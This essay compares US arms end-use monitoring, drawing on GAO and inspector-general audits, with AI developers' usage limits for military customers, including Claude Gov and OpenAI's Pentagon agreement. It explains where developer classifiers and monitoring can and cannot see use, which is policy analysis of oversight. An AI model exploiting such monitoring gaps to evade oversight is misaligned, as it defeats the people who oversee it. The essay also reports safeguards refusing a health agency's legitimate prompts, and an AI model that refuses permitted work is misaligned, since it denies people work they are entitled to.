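# Where arms end-use monitoring fails as an analogy for AI usage limits

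## What is end-use monitoring of arms, and why is it compared with limits on military AI?

End-use monitoring means the checks a state makes, before or after it exports weapons, to see that the buyer holds and uses them as promised. The promise, usually a signed certificate or a contract clause, is called an end-use assurance, and all major arms exporters ask for one in some form. Bromley (2015) compared US and European practice in *End-Use Controls* and found that the restrictions generally ban re-export to some or all other states, ban handing the goods to other users, or set specific limits on how, where and by whom the goods may be used. The bans guard against diversion, in which exported goods pass to someone the exporter did not authorise. Limits on use also cover misuse, in which an authorised user does something forbidden with the goods.

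Some AI developers now sell to armed forces and intelligence services and, like arms suppliers, attach conditions to the sale. In both cases, a supplier provides something powerful to a state on written terms and wants to know afterwards whether the state has kept them. The question of whether AI developers can use arms practice as a precedent became pressing in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Department of Defense until September 2025) disputed such terms.

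### One export, from application to consequence

The United States runs the most elaborate checks, under two programmes. Blue Lantern, which the State Department has operated since 1990, covers direct commercial sales, in which a US company sells to a foreign buyer under a government licence. The Department of War's Golden Sentry covers sales and grants from the US government to another government. Both now rest on a 1996 provision of the U.S. Code, *End-use monitoring of defense articles and defense services*. It requires, but only "to the extent practicable", "reasonable assurance" that recipients comply with US requirements on use, transfer and security.

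Suppose the defence ministry of a country outside NATO orders 500 machine guns, worth $5 million, from a US manufacturer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles*, the manufacturer must register with the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, the State Department office that licenses arms exports, and then apply for a licence. It attaches the contract or purchase order and lists the freight forwarders. Before applying, it must establish who the end user is, what the guns are for and where they will go, because the licence will cover only that user, use and destination. Firearms worth $1 million or more also require a certification to Congress, and for most countries outside NATO the Directorate must then wait at least 30 days before it approves the sale.

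Machine guns are "significant military equipment", a legal category that requires a completed Form DSP-83, the "nontransfer and use certificate", before the Directorate will issue a licence. The foreign consignee, the foreign end user and the US company all sign the form. The foreign signatories give an assurance that they will not re-export, resell or otherwise dispose of the guns outside the named country, or to any other person, without the State Department's prior written approval. Although the form's name mentions use, the assurance described in the regulation is about where the guns go. The duty to keep to the stated use comes from a separate rule, which requires the same written approval for any change of end use.

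The Directorate may now order a pre-licence check. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the procedure in *Export Controls* (2023). Analysts pick cases based on warning signs about the user, goods, country or shipment, referrals from other officials, and matches with a watch list. They cable the US embassy in the buyer's country, often with specific questions. Embassy staff then write to the host government or the company concerned. The Directorate recommends that they also visit, particularly if the buyer is new, because letters and telephone calls may reveal little about ownership, security or stock-keeping. The staff want to know whether the end user is who the application claims, whether it really ordered these guns, and whether the details of the deal match.

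All exports under the arms regulations are subject to Blue Lantern, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *End-use monitoring*, but most applications are never checked. In fiscal year 2021 the State Department began 281 checks against 19,125 authorisations and requests, or roughly one in seventy. The department deliberately checks cases where analysts expect trouble, so the results don't show how buyers behave on average.

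If the company gets the licence, it files the export details electronically with US customs at least eight hours before departure by air or truck, or 24 hours before departure by sea or rail. Its invoice must name the end user and the country of destination, and carry a warning that the goods may not go to anyone else without US approval. The licence expires after four years, or once the company has shipped the full quantity if that is sooner.

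A post-shipment check follows the same steps of cable, inquiry and perhaps visit, but the embassy asks whether the ministry has received the guns and is using them as the licence allows. Staff report back, and the Directorate closes the case as favourable, unfavourable or "no action", which can mean, for instance, that practical obstacles kept the embassy from finishing. A case can be closed as unfavourable without anyone having caught the buyer misusing a weapon. In fiscal 2025, 27 percent of closed cases ended unfavourably, most commonly because of a refusal to cooperate, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, a summary of the State Department's annual report.

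Before licensing, the Directorate can respond by returning the application, adding conditions or refusing it. After shipment, it can suspend or revoke the licence, and under the U.S. Code the Secretary of State may do so without notice whenever the Secretary thinks it advisable. The Directorate also updates its watch list, so the ministry's next order is likely to get a closer look, and it can open civil proceedings or refer the case to criminal investigators. Revocation stops the export of any guns still in the manufacturer's warehouse but does not recover those already in the ministry's armoury.

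If the ministry had bought from the US government instead, Golden Sentry would apply, and its terms would be part of the sales agreement between the two governments. Under the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's manual, *End Use Monitoring (EUM)*, the buyer agrees to use the arms only for their intended purpose, not to transfer them without written consent, to guard them about as well as the United States would, and to let US officials observe them. American military staff at the embassy make routine observations at least once a quarter, usually while on other business at the buyer's bases. More sensitive items get enhanced monitoring. Inspectors generally certify the storage site before delivery, and embassy staff then inspect it every year and count the items by serial number. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) cites one official who said he always checked the seals on missile containers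 and, if a seal was broken, examined the missile for tampering. Where fighting keeps US staff away, the agency may let the buyer count its own stock and report the result.

The State Department investigates suspected violations. GAO sorts them into purpose violations (using the arms for something unauthorised), transfer violations (passing them on) and security violations (failing to guard them). If the President or Congress determines that a violation is substantial, the buyer becomes ineligible for further transfers until the President finds that the violation has stopped and accepts assurances that it will not recur. A usage limit on an AI model is mostly a limit on purpose, and GAO concluded in 2022 that the Pentagon's monitoring was not designed to identify purpose violations.

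Monitoring is less extensive elsewhere. Bromley found that British officials concentrate on assessing risk before export, and that Sweden sometimes reserved a right to inspect on site but never used it systematically, largely because it lacked staff and money. More European states have since adopted inspections after delivery, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *The national implementation of export controls*.

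### What an AI developer supplies, and on what terms

An AI model of the kind that armies buy is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces by training the model on large amounts of data. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, so who can use it depends largely on where the file is stored.

With hosted access, the model runs on computers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. The customer sends a request, or prompt, over a network and receives only the model's answer. With self-hosting, the customer has the model's weights and runs them on computers it controls. Anyone with suitable machines can self-host an open-weight model, because its developer has put the weights up for download. A classified deployment is a model installed on a secret government network that outsiders, including the developer, cannot reach.

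The developer's usage policy sets out in writing what customers may and may not do with the model. The developer can help enforce it with software such as a classifier, which is a second, smaller model that scores prompts or answers for signs of forbidden use. If a score passes some threshold, the system can block the answer or set the exchange aside for a person to read. Usage telemetry is what the developer learns about use, whether from billing totals or from the full text of prompts.

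An intelligence service's terms might let it use a hosted model to translate foreign broadcasts but not to compile files on its own citizens. If an analyst there pastes in a list of domestic telephone records and asks who has been calling whom, only the content of the request breaks the terms. This isn't diversion, because the analyst works for the right customer and is logged in to the right account. Diversion would occur if, for example, a contractor copied the weights from a self-hosted system and passed them to another government.

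### The 2024 proposal to adapt Blue Lantern

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) bring Blue Lantern into AI governance in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. They examine how states could detect training runs and data centres that violate a future treaty on AI development. They describe ten detection methods, including satellite imagery, energy monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections.

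Blue Lantern is the precedent for only one of the ten methods, the analysis of customs data. Governments would check import and export records for the specialised chips that large AI facilities need. If a region suddenly imported far more chips than its declared data centres could explain, that would suggest a hidden data centre. Wasil and colleagues suggest that checks like Blue Lantern's, before and after shipment, could help monitor "the movement and use of critical AI hardware components" along the chip supply chain. They also note that a state could evade the method by making its own chips or using older ones.

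The proposal is sensible and stays close to what Blue Lantern already does. A chip is physical equipment shipped across a border, so an official can check whether it reached the building named on the paperwork. The paper calls Blue Lantern successful at reducing diversion and uncovering violations, but it cites the State Department, which runs the programme.

Their claim is much narrower than one about usage terms. In their proposal, "use" means the use of hardware, and the offence is building or training something without permission. A chip in the right data centre would pass a Blue Lantern check whatever the model running on it was doing, including sorting the analyst's telephone records. Chip-based reporting, another of their ten methods, would come closer to monitoring use, since the hardware would send an alert if someone ran it for an unauthorised purpose. They caution that some methods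 of this type need more research and that nobody yet knows how well they would work in practice. Going from tracking chips to policing what a customer asks of a finished model requires assuming that the conditions that make arms checks possible also hold for models.

### What arms monitoring takes for granted

Several of those conditions are so ordinary in the arms trade that they hardly appear in the rules. Inspectors can count machine guns and locate them. The licence covers a fixed quantity, and enhanced monitoring relies on serial numbers and certified storerooms. The guns also don't multiply, so a ministry that received 500 has at most those 500 a year later, and if an inspector finds 460, the ministry needs to explain the missing 40. US law does direct the President to prevent the diversion of weapons technology through reverse engineering, but copying weapons that way is slow and takes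 engineers and a factory.

Suppliers have less control over arms after delivery. Responsibility and legal ownership pass to the buyer, and the exporter's main remaining power is to refuse the next sale. Bromley described technologies that could track weapons, control who uses them and in some cases disable them remotely, but among the states he studied, only the United States had used new technology to tighten its end-use controls.

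The remaining conditions concern the parties. The checker is a state, which has embassies to send the cables to and a customs service at its ports. The buyer is a foreign state, or at least someone on foreign soil, and the promise is often one that one government makes to another. For instance, when a buyer wants to pass US-supplied arms to a third country, the DSCA manual requires the new recipient's assurances to come from an official who can legally bind that whole government, normally someone in the foreign ministry.

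| Arms monitoring assumes that | The AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| inspectors can count the item and find it in a place | a file of weights on some computer, or an account with hosted access |
| the item does not multiply | copies of the weights |
| the supplier's hold weakens after delivery | hosted access, which the developer provides afresh with every prompt, or self-hosted weights, which it hands over once |
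| the checker is a state | the developer, a private company |
| the customer is a foreign state | any government that buys, including the developer's own |

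## How has arms monitoring fared against governments that broke their terms?

A government that monitors arms it has exported may want to check custody (whether the buyer still has the weapons, stores them securely and has not passed them on) or conduct (whether the buyer has used them as it promised). Inspectors can settle most questions of custody by counting the weapons by serial number, but they learn almost nothing about conduct this way, because a rifle that soldiers have fired at protesters goes back into the same rack.

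US law calls for assurance about both the custody and the use of arms, but in practice the programmes mostly check custody. The Pentagon's guidance describes Golden Sentry as a way to verify that recipients use arms in line with their agreements. Officials, however, told GAO for *Northern Triangle* (2022), an audit of US equipment in El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras, that the programme was designed to verify that recipients still had the equipment and were protecting it. They said they relied mainly on third-party reports to learn of misuse, but they had not considered investigating the allegations in the reports that GAO had found. Some routine checks were very light. Embassy staff completed one by looking at a social media post of a US-supplied aircraft taking on COVID-19 vaccines, and another by watching five helicopters fly over an independence day celebration.

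### Custody: large gaps, some of them repaired

Blue Lantern, the State Department's programme for monitoring commercial arms sales, started more than 390 checks in 82 countries in fiscal 2025, up from 292 the year before, and closed more than 350, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Of the closed checks, 27 percent were unfavourable, down from more than a third in fiscal 2024, the year covered by the firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. Refusal to cooperate was a cause in 55 cases, up from 32. In 29 cases, officials had derogatory information about a foreign party or thought it unreliable. They could not confirm that anyone had ordered or received the goods in 20 cases, could not confirm that the foreign party existed in nine, and found no secure storage in five. Some cases presumably had several causes, since these counts add up to more than the roughly 95 unfavourable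 cases. The leading causes do not include using a weapon for a forbidden purpose.

The United States struggled to carry out its stricter checks during the war in Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, the US embassy in Kyiv closed, and thousands of sensitive items began to arrive while US staff were unable to count them. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD’s Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024) found that by June 2023 Ukraine had received $1.699 billion worth of arms that required enhanced monitoring, and that inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of that, or 59 percent. The inspector general, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, blamed a shortage of staff, limits on their movement, weak controls on data, and the lack of any procedure for such checks in a war zone until December 2022. An overdue inventory does not mean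 that a weapon is missing, and the inspector general did not try to establish whether anyone had diverted arms.

The backlog then shrank quickly. By May 2024 the overdue share was down to 12 percent, worth $200 million, although Ukraine's holdings had grown to $2.61 billion. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) attributes the drop to better procedures at the US office and reporting by the Ukrainian forces, who counted much of the stock themselves. The Pentagon's database still held no inventory data for 30 percent of the US-made weapons that Ukraine had received from other countries that bought them earlier.

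Custody checks on sensitive US arms in Israel got worse after the Gaza war began. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring in Israel* (2025), as reported in Noury's *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025), found that the Pentagon had records for 69 percent of these items before the war and 44 percent in November 2024. Officials could not track 42 deliveries, containing more than four million munitions, because Israel had already sent much of the equipment into its operations. The auditors also blamed a lack of staff.

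Lapses happen in peacetime too. GAO found that embassy staff in El Salvador had checked only 35 of the 303 items that needed enhanced monitoring, because they wrongly believed the other 268 were exempt. Still, most of these custody failures have ordinary remedies, such as more inspectors, better lists and a procedure written before fighting begins.

### Conduct: four governments under suspicion

During Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon, reports emerged that Israeli forces had used US-supplied cluster munitions in populated areas. The United States had sold these weapons, which scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, subject to limits on their use. The Reagan administration told Congress that Israel might have violated its agreement, and in July it suspended further deliveries of cluster munitions. The suspension lasted until 1988. This was an unusually firm response to misuse by a close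 partner, but it covered only one class of weapon and left Israel with the munitions it already had.

The war in Yemen involved far more weapons. A coalition led by Saudi Arabia, whose other main member was the United Arab Emirates (UAE), fought the Houthi movement there from 2015. The UN estimates that some 23,000 coalition airstrikes had killed or injured more than 18,000 civilians by August 2021, according to WTOP's *No sign US tracked if its aid was used in Yemen attacks* (2022). Over roughly the same years, the Pentagon administered at least $54.6 billion of military support to the two states, most of it arms and services they bought.

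The possible breach was public knowledge, and the US government had its own indications that the coalition might have used American weapons in strikes that harmed civilians. Yet GAO's *Yemen* (2022) found that neither the Pentagon nor the State Department could produce an example of a report or investigation into possible unauthorised use. They did investigate possible unauthorised transfers in the same war. In 2020 officials checked allegations that the UAE had given US armoured vehicles to partners in Yemen without approval, and the State Department later considered the matter closed. Officials also looked into a claim that Saudi Arabia had dropped two anti-tank missiles by air in 2015 and lost control of them.

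This was partly because nobody had settled what counted as a breach. Neither department's policy defined "misuse" or "unauthorized use", and officials at both said that use that harmed civilians would not necessarily count as either. The Pentagon agency in charge expected its staff to report such harm only if they had credible information that the buyer had violated the law of war. US military staff in Saudi Arabia said that everything sold to the kingdom had to be for defensive purposes, but could not define defensive equipment when GAO asked.

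The State Department also paused two munitions sales to Saudi Arabia over concerns about civilian harm. After President Biden announced in February 2021 that US support for offensive operations would end, the department tried to separate offensive from defensive sales. That November it approved air-to-air missiles for the kingdom, reasoning that they are not used against ground targets. It also followed the work of the coalition's own investigators, who presented 48 cases in press briefings and found the coalition responsible for civilian casualties in eight. In 2023 the department introduced a procedure for handling reports that a foreign force may have harmed civilians with US arms. GAO later noted that the procedure includes a check for possible violations.

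The case in Guatemala was small and much easier to see. Between 2013 and 2018 the United States gave the country 220 Jeeps for task forces that fought drug trafficking, mainly near the borders. On 31 August 2018 President Jimmy Morales announced he would not renew the mandate of a UN-backed anti-corruption commission, which was reportedly investigating his campaign finances. The same day, seven of the Jeeps, armed with mounted weapons, circled the US embassy and later parked in front of the commission's headquarters. US officials saw this as intimidation. A Guatemalan official said the Jeeps had gone out to "protect different justice and security entities".

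According to GAO, the Pentagon signed an agreement in October 2018 to give 38 more Jeeps to another of the task forces, then halted the transfer. After further sightings in Guatemala City, a policy review concluded that the Guatemalan government had repeatedly misused the vehicles, and in February 2019 the Pentagon stopped giving the task forces equipment and training. It had no authority to take back the Jeeps it had already delivered. In October 2021, a new allegation emerged through press reports and social media that a task force had used Jeeps against people protesting over a mine. US officials could not establish where or when the accompanying photographs had been taken. In May 2022, the Pentagon asked Guatemala to move the Jeeps to the army. Guatemala agreed, but had not done so by mid-July.

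Neither the State Department nor the Pentagon opened a formal investigation into any of the five allegations, and at first each recorded only one of them. The Jeeps were supplied under a counter-narcotics law that Golden Sentry does not cover, so the State Department decided that it was not responsible for investigating. The Pentagon said that it only reports allegations and leaves investigation to State. The case therefore partly reflects a gap in what the monitoring program covers. The United States cut off the task forces but not Guatemala as a whole. Weeks before GAO published its audit, the US embassy announced a $4.4 million donation of American military equipment, including 95 vehicles, according to Air Force Times' *US-donated military vehicles misused in Guatemala, watchdog says* (2022).

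### From a suspected breach to a penalty

These cases could be exceptions. In 2025 GAO reviewed how the State Department handles suspected violations in general, using a Pentagon list of 158 incidents, most reported between 2019 and 2024. Embassy staff found many of these during their checks, buyers reported 15 themselves, and 12 came from news or social media. Of the 53 cases still open in February 2025, 23 had been with the State Department for more than three years.

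The department had told Congress of three violations since January 2019, all of them failures of custody. One involved arms that a recipient had failed to secure, and the other two involved US vehicles in the hands of a hostile armed group. The department judged all three to be less than "substantial", the level at which the law can bar a country from further transfers. Even when a violation is substantial, the President can let some sales continue by certifying that a cut-off would seriously harm US security, unless Congress passes a resolution finding a substantial violation.

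The list showed that an adversary had obtained US equipment, including an anti-tank missile whose serial number was on record. The case was marked closed, but the official responsible told GAO that he had never investigated it. Another official did not recall a report that a US military vehicle had gone to a terrorist organisation. While 12 incidents that GAO picked for closer study were under investigation, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries concerned. GAO chose the 12 for variety, so they are not a representative sample, and an open investigation is not proof of a breach. The approvals do show that suspicion alone seldom holds up a sale.

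The State Department agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, including deadlines for investigations and written findings. The larger change since then came on 6 February 2026, when President Trump issued the executive order *Establishing an America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026). He gave the Secretary of War 90 days to set clear criteria for which weapons need enhanced monitoring. He also ordered the Departments of State, War and Commerce to form a group to coordinate their checks, and asked for a plan to reduce the process for approving transfers to third parties, which the order calls "onerous".

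This could mean stricter or looser monitoring. The order presents the new criteria and the group as ways to improve compliance and reduce diversion. The White House's public summary, *President Donald J. Trump Establishes the America First Arms Transfer Strategy* (2026), lists the review of the criteria among steps to cut delay and bureaucracy. The Stimson Center's *The America First Arms Transfer Strategy Reorders US Arms Transfer Priorities* argues that the order as a whole puts commercial aims ahead of strategic ones. Clear criteria could help inspectors spend their time on the weapons that matter most, but monitoring would still consist of counting weapons and checking that they are guarded. The order does not set up any check on how buyers use what they receive.

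### The case for the system

Arms monitoring can reasonably be defended on the grounds that the published record is bound to look worse than the reality, because auditors go where someone has alleged a problem. A defence ministry that keeps its missiles locked up because it expects an annual count will never appear in a GAO report, and neither will a buyer that decides against passing rifles to a neighbour because it wants spare parts next year.

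Much of the work is also done quietly. State Department officials told GAO that they had used diplomacy with the coalition in Yemen to address civilian harm, and US officers ran quarterly seminars for the Saudi military on how to reduce it. Embassy staff in four countries said that if they found a problem such as a storeroom door with the wrong lock, they might get the partner to fix it before reporting a violation. Such repairs may do more good than a penalty, and counts of sanctions rarely include them. The best evidence that effort helps comes from Ukraine. The Intercept (2025) criticizes the State Department's vague reporting rules, but argues from the Ukrainian figures that control improves when governments put money and staff into it.

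This defence is fairly convincing for custody but much weaker for conduct. Deterrence requires the buyer to expect that someone will notice misconduct, and the Pentagon has mostly relied on outsiders to notice it. The State Department kept so few records of its quiet diplomacy that staff had to search old emails to answer GAO's questions. It would be unfair to conclude that nothing happened in the undocumented cases, but the department can't show that its diplomacy worked. The Pentagon also had not fully measured whether its training reduced civilian harm in Yemen.

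### Four lessons, stated so that they can fail

The cases are few and auditors did not choose them at random, so any lessons about enforcement are best treated as hypotheses.

If vague terms are hard to enforce, suppliers should confirm a larger share of suspected breaches when the term names a place, a unit or an item than when it names a purpose. GAO describes two State Department cases that fit this hypothesis. In one, officials suspected that a country was using an aircraft for unauthorised purposes, but the department found no violation because the sales agreement had not clearly defined the limits on use. In the other, the department confirmed a breach because a country had moved US-supplied fighter jets to bases that Washington had not approved. Guatemala fits too, since armed Jeeps meant for fighting drug traffickers near the border were plainly being misused when they appeared outside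 an embassy. Repeated cases of suppliers enforcing broad wording such as "legitimate self-defense" would count against the hypothesis.

A second lesson is that the supplier must agree on access with the buyer before delivery, while the buyer still wants something. Several US embassy teams told GAO that security problems or limits set by the host government had kept them from sites with sensitive weapons. Refusal to cooperate is also the most common cause of an unfavourable Blue Lantern result. If so, buyers who accept inspection terms before delivery should admit inspectors more often than buyers asked afterwards. Ukraine is a partial counterexample, because its forces agreed on a reporting procedure in late 2022, when thousands of items had already arrived, though it was still waiting for more. Access may depend less on when the agreement is made than on whether the buyer still needs the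 next shipment.

Confirming a violation changes little unless a consequence is fixed beforehand. The legal bar on further transfers is severe, but it applies only if the violation is found to be substantial, which State Department officials call a subjective judgement. In one case, though, after confirming an unauthorised transfer, the State Department paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there, even though no automatic rule required it to. A fair test would compare what buyers receive in the years after a confirmed breach, with and without an automatic penalty.

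The last hypothesis is that the more a supplier has at stake in the relationship, the weaker its sanctions will be. Bromley describes two Swedish cases that come close to a controlled comparison. In 2009 Swedish anti-tank missiles sold to Venezuela were found with the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla group, and Sweden's licensing authority suspended all exports to Venezuela. In 2012 Swedish recoilless rifles sold to India were found with Myanmar's army, and there is no sign that India's licences were affected. India was a major prospective customer for Swedish weapons, whereas Sweden had already stopped arms exports to Venezuela in 2006. Bromley notes other differences: India cooperated more with the inquiry, and its rifles went to a state, although one under an EU arms embargo. A Pentagon official described the same pressure on a smaller scale when he told GAO that embassy staff might not report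 badly secured night-vision devices for fear of disrupting relations with the host country. The 1982 suspension counts against this hypothesis, because Israel was one of Washington's closest partners and still went six years without new American cluster munitions.

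## What can an AI developer see of a military customer's use?

Arms inspectors can count a buyer's missiles but seldom learn how the buyer has used them. AI models look easier to monitor, because every prompt to a hosted model must reach the computer it runs on, creating a record that somebody could keep. People often conclude that AI developers, unlike arms exporters, can see how their customers behave.

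What a developer can see depends on who runs the computer the model is on, because whoever runs it can store the prompts, read them and screen them with classifiers. The developer often runs it for ordinary commercial customers, but in the best-documented case of secret military work, the customer and its contractors ran it.

### Commercial and government clouds

A developer can see much of what customers do through commercial hosted access, because their prompts go to computers that it or its cloud partner runs. It can keep logs, have staff read them and change its classifiers at any time, within the privacy terms it has agreed to. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon's decision to bar it as a supplier, describes the safeguards in the commercial version of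 Anthropic's model, Claude. They can detect activity Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and in some cases they intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also lists blocking safeguards and monitoring among that company's methods.

These safeguards also apply to government users. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the general commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. Once Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government so the agency could continue its work. A developer can therefore enforce limits on an official customer through hosted access, but the same controls may block legitimate work when they lack information about who is asking or why.

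A government cloud is a set of data centres that a commercial cloud company runs to official security standards. Anthropic offers Claude on government clouds through Amazon and Google, for work up to the highest levels of sensitivity below classified (*Responsible AI that meets government needs*). In February 2026, OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that the company says 3 million civilian and military staff use (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*). Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work at the end of August, after months of security testing. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models for 'warfighter needs'* reports that the Pentagon adopted a version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, at the same time.

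In this arrangement, the cloud company runs the machines, the agency controls the accounts and the developer supplies the model. Any of the three could hold the logs, and the contract determines which of them may read prompts or change classifiers. Even the cloud company may know little about what happens on its machines. When Microsoft reviewed an Israeli military unit's use of its cloud in 2025, it relied on its own business records, not the customer's content.

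Developers may also agree to screen less. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified systems. One of its sources thought usage terms hardly mattered there because people would mostly use the models to make PowerPoint slides. That is probably true of most prompts, but some forbidden surveillance could still happen on an unclassified system, because personal data about Americans an agency has bought from a commercial broker need not be secret.

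### Claude Gov

Anthropic built the Claude Gov models for national-security customers. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Axios reported that Claude was the only model on the military's classified systems in early 2026, and that it was available there through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence services.

The court found that Anthropic's role in deployment ends once it has provided the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The cloud providers and the Pentagon then test the model with prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback. The model does not change after approval. Anthropic cannot send out an update, as a software company might, and has to train a replacement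 that goes through the same testing.

The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one. As of January 2026, it permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that kill without human control.

A safeguard in Claude Gov records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. The safeguard cannot block an answer or change how the model behaves. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company cannot enforce by technical means.

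Suppose the analyst who asks a model about domestic telephone records works on such a network. The safeguard may give the prompt a high score, but the score stays on the network. The model answers unless its training leads it to refuse. Nobody at Anthropic learns of the request, and anyone else learns of it only if the government or its contractors look at the scores.

These findings rest mainly on a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The company had a reason to stress how little access it had, because the Pentagon had justified barring it partly by warning of hidden "backdoors". The Pentagon had just as strong a reason to prove that the company did have access, but it offered no evidence of this and largely abandoned the argument. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case in April, gives the same account in more detail. It says that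 after deployment the company cannot operate or access classifiers, other runtime monitoring systems or "probes", which read a model's internal activity for signs of particular content.

Before these filings, outsiders could not easily tell what Anthropic saw. One of Axios' sources doubted the company's claim that it could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use. Another said that Anthropic had visibility and was confident that the Pentagon was following its policies. The court's finding that Anthropic had no "direct visibility" supports the first source, but does not rule out the company hearing about uses from partners.

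Learning about military use from partners has not worked well. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about the law, ethics or the model's ability to do the job. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael still listed the questioning among his reasons for considering Anthropic a risk. A supplier without logs may have to rely on such conversations, but the Pentagon treated this one as a hostile act.

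Later events fit the court's description. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification" (The Intercept, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know.

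Before delivery, Anthropic can train a model to refuse certain requests. Trained refusals need no monitoring and work on a network that the developer can't reach. But the model can judge a request only from the conversation and any files it can open, and the customer can test for refusals and turn down a model that refuses too often. Anthropic itself trained Claude Gov to handle classified material that its standard models may refuse.

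### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day the government announced it was cutting off Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: the Pentagon may not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. OpenAI argued that other developers had relied mainly on usage policies in national-security work, and that its own limits were easier to enforce.

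The Pentagon may use the models only through the cloud. OpenAI runs what it calls a safety stack, including classifiers that it can update. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI says this arrangement lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

If the arrangement works as described, it differs from Claude Gov at each step of the telephone-records example. An OpenAI classifier would score the prompt, a cleared employee could learn of the score, and the company could adjust the classifier if the classifier missed a later request of the same kind. A developer normally can't see into a classified network, and OpenAI's solution is to place some of its own software and people inside. *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (Axios, 2026) reported before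 the deal that the company wanted to keep strengthening its monitoring as it learned from real use, and wanted cleared researchers who could track that use.

The restriction to the cloud doesn't depend on anyone monitoring how the model is used. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device itself, so keeping the model in a data centre rules out that use. This argument is convincing for a drone that has to operate after losing its radio link, but less convincing for a weapon that stays connected, or for a system in which a cloud model picks targets and other software passes them on.

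Some of the contract's wording is also hard to check. It allows "all lawful purposes", and it bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Language added on 2 March forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans, so OpenAI would have to show what someone intended to establish a breach. Under another assurance announced the same day, the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), will not use the service without a new agreement. This is much easier to verify, because anyone with a list of accounts could look for NSA users, much as US officials could see that a buyer had moved its fighter jets to an unapproved base.

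Amodei harshly criticised the deal in a memo to his staff, which later leaked. He wrote that in military settings such safeguards were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater", as The Decoder reports. He argued partly on technical grounds that a model does not "know" whether a human is involved in what it is helping to do. Fortune (2026) reported that the memo drew a backlash even from people who had broadly sympathised with Anthropic, and Amodei apologised. He was writing about a competitor that had just won a deal his own company had lost, and the safeguards he criticised went further than those on Claude Gov. His technical point is still sound, because no classifier can detect a fact that is absent from the material it reads.

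OpenAI had already published an answer to milder doubts, which relied on the combination of its safety stack, cloud deployment, contract, existing law and cleared staff. Asked whether the deal would allow mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, it replied that it was "confident that this cannot happen". Several imperfect checks should catch more than a contract alone, so the comparison with Claude Gov favours OpenAI. Its confidence still seems excessive, because none of the technical safeguards it describes would show what officials do with an answer.

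There is little evidence of how the agreement has worked. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's contracts with AI developers and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. An amendment to OpenAI's contract dated 27 February has a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The released papers for xAI and Google contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for their documents on classified networks.

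The amendment confirms that OpenAI will place engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations. It describes their work as helping government staff install and use the system. These engineers could notice misuse, but reporting it would be awkward because their main task is to make the model useful to the people they would have to report.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that one version of the contract called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft, and that it rejected the wording and the Pentagon removed it. A Justice Department lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement hours later. If OpenAI is right, it successfully defended one of its safeguards. The request still shows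 that the Pentagon wanted a model that seldom refused, and it will presumably also want any classifier to block few answers.

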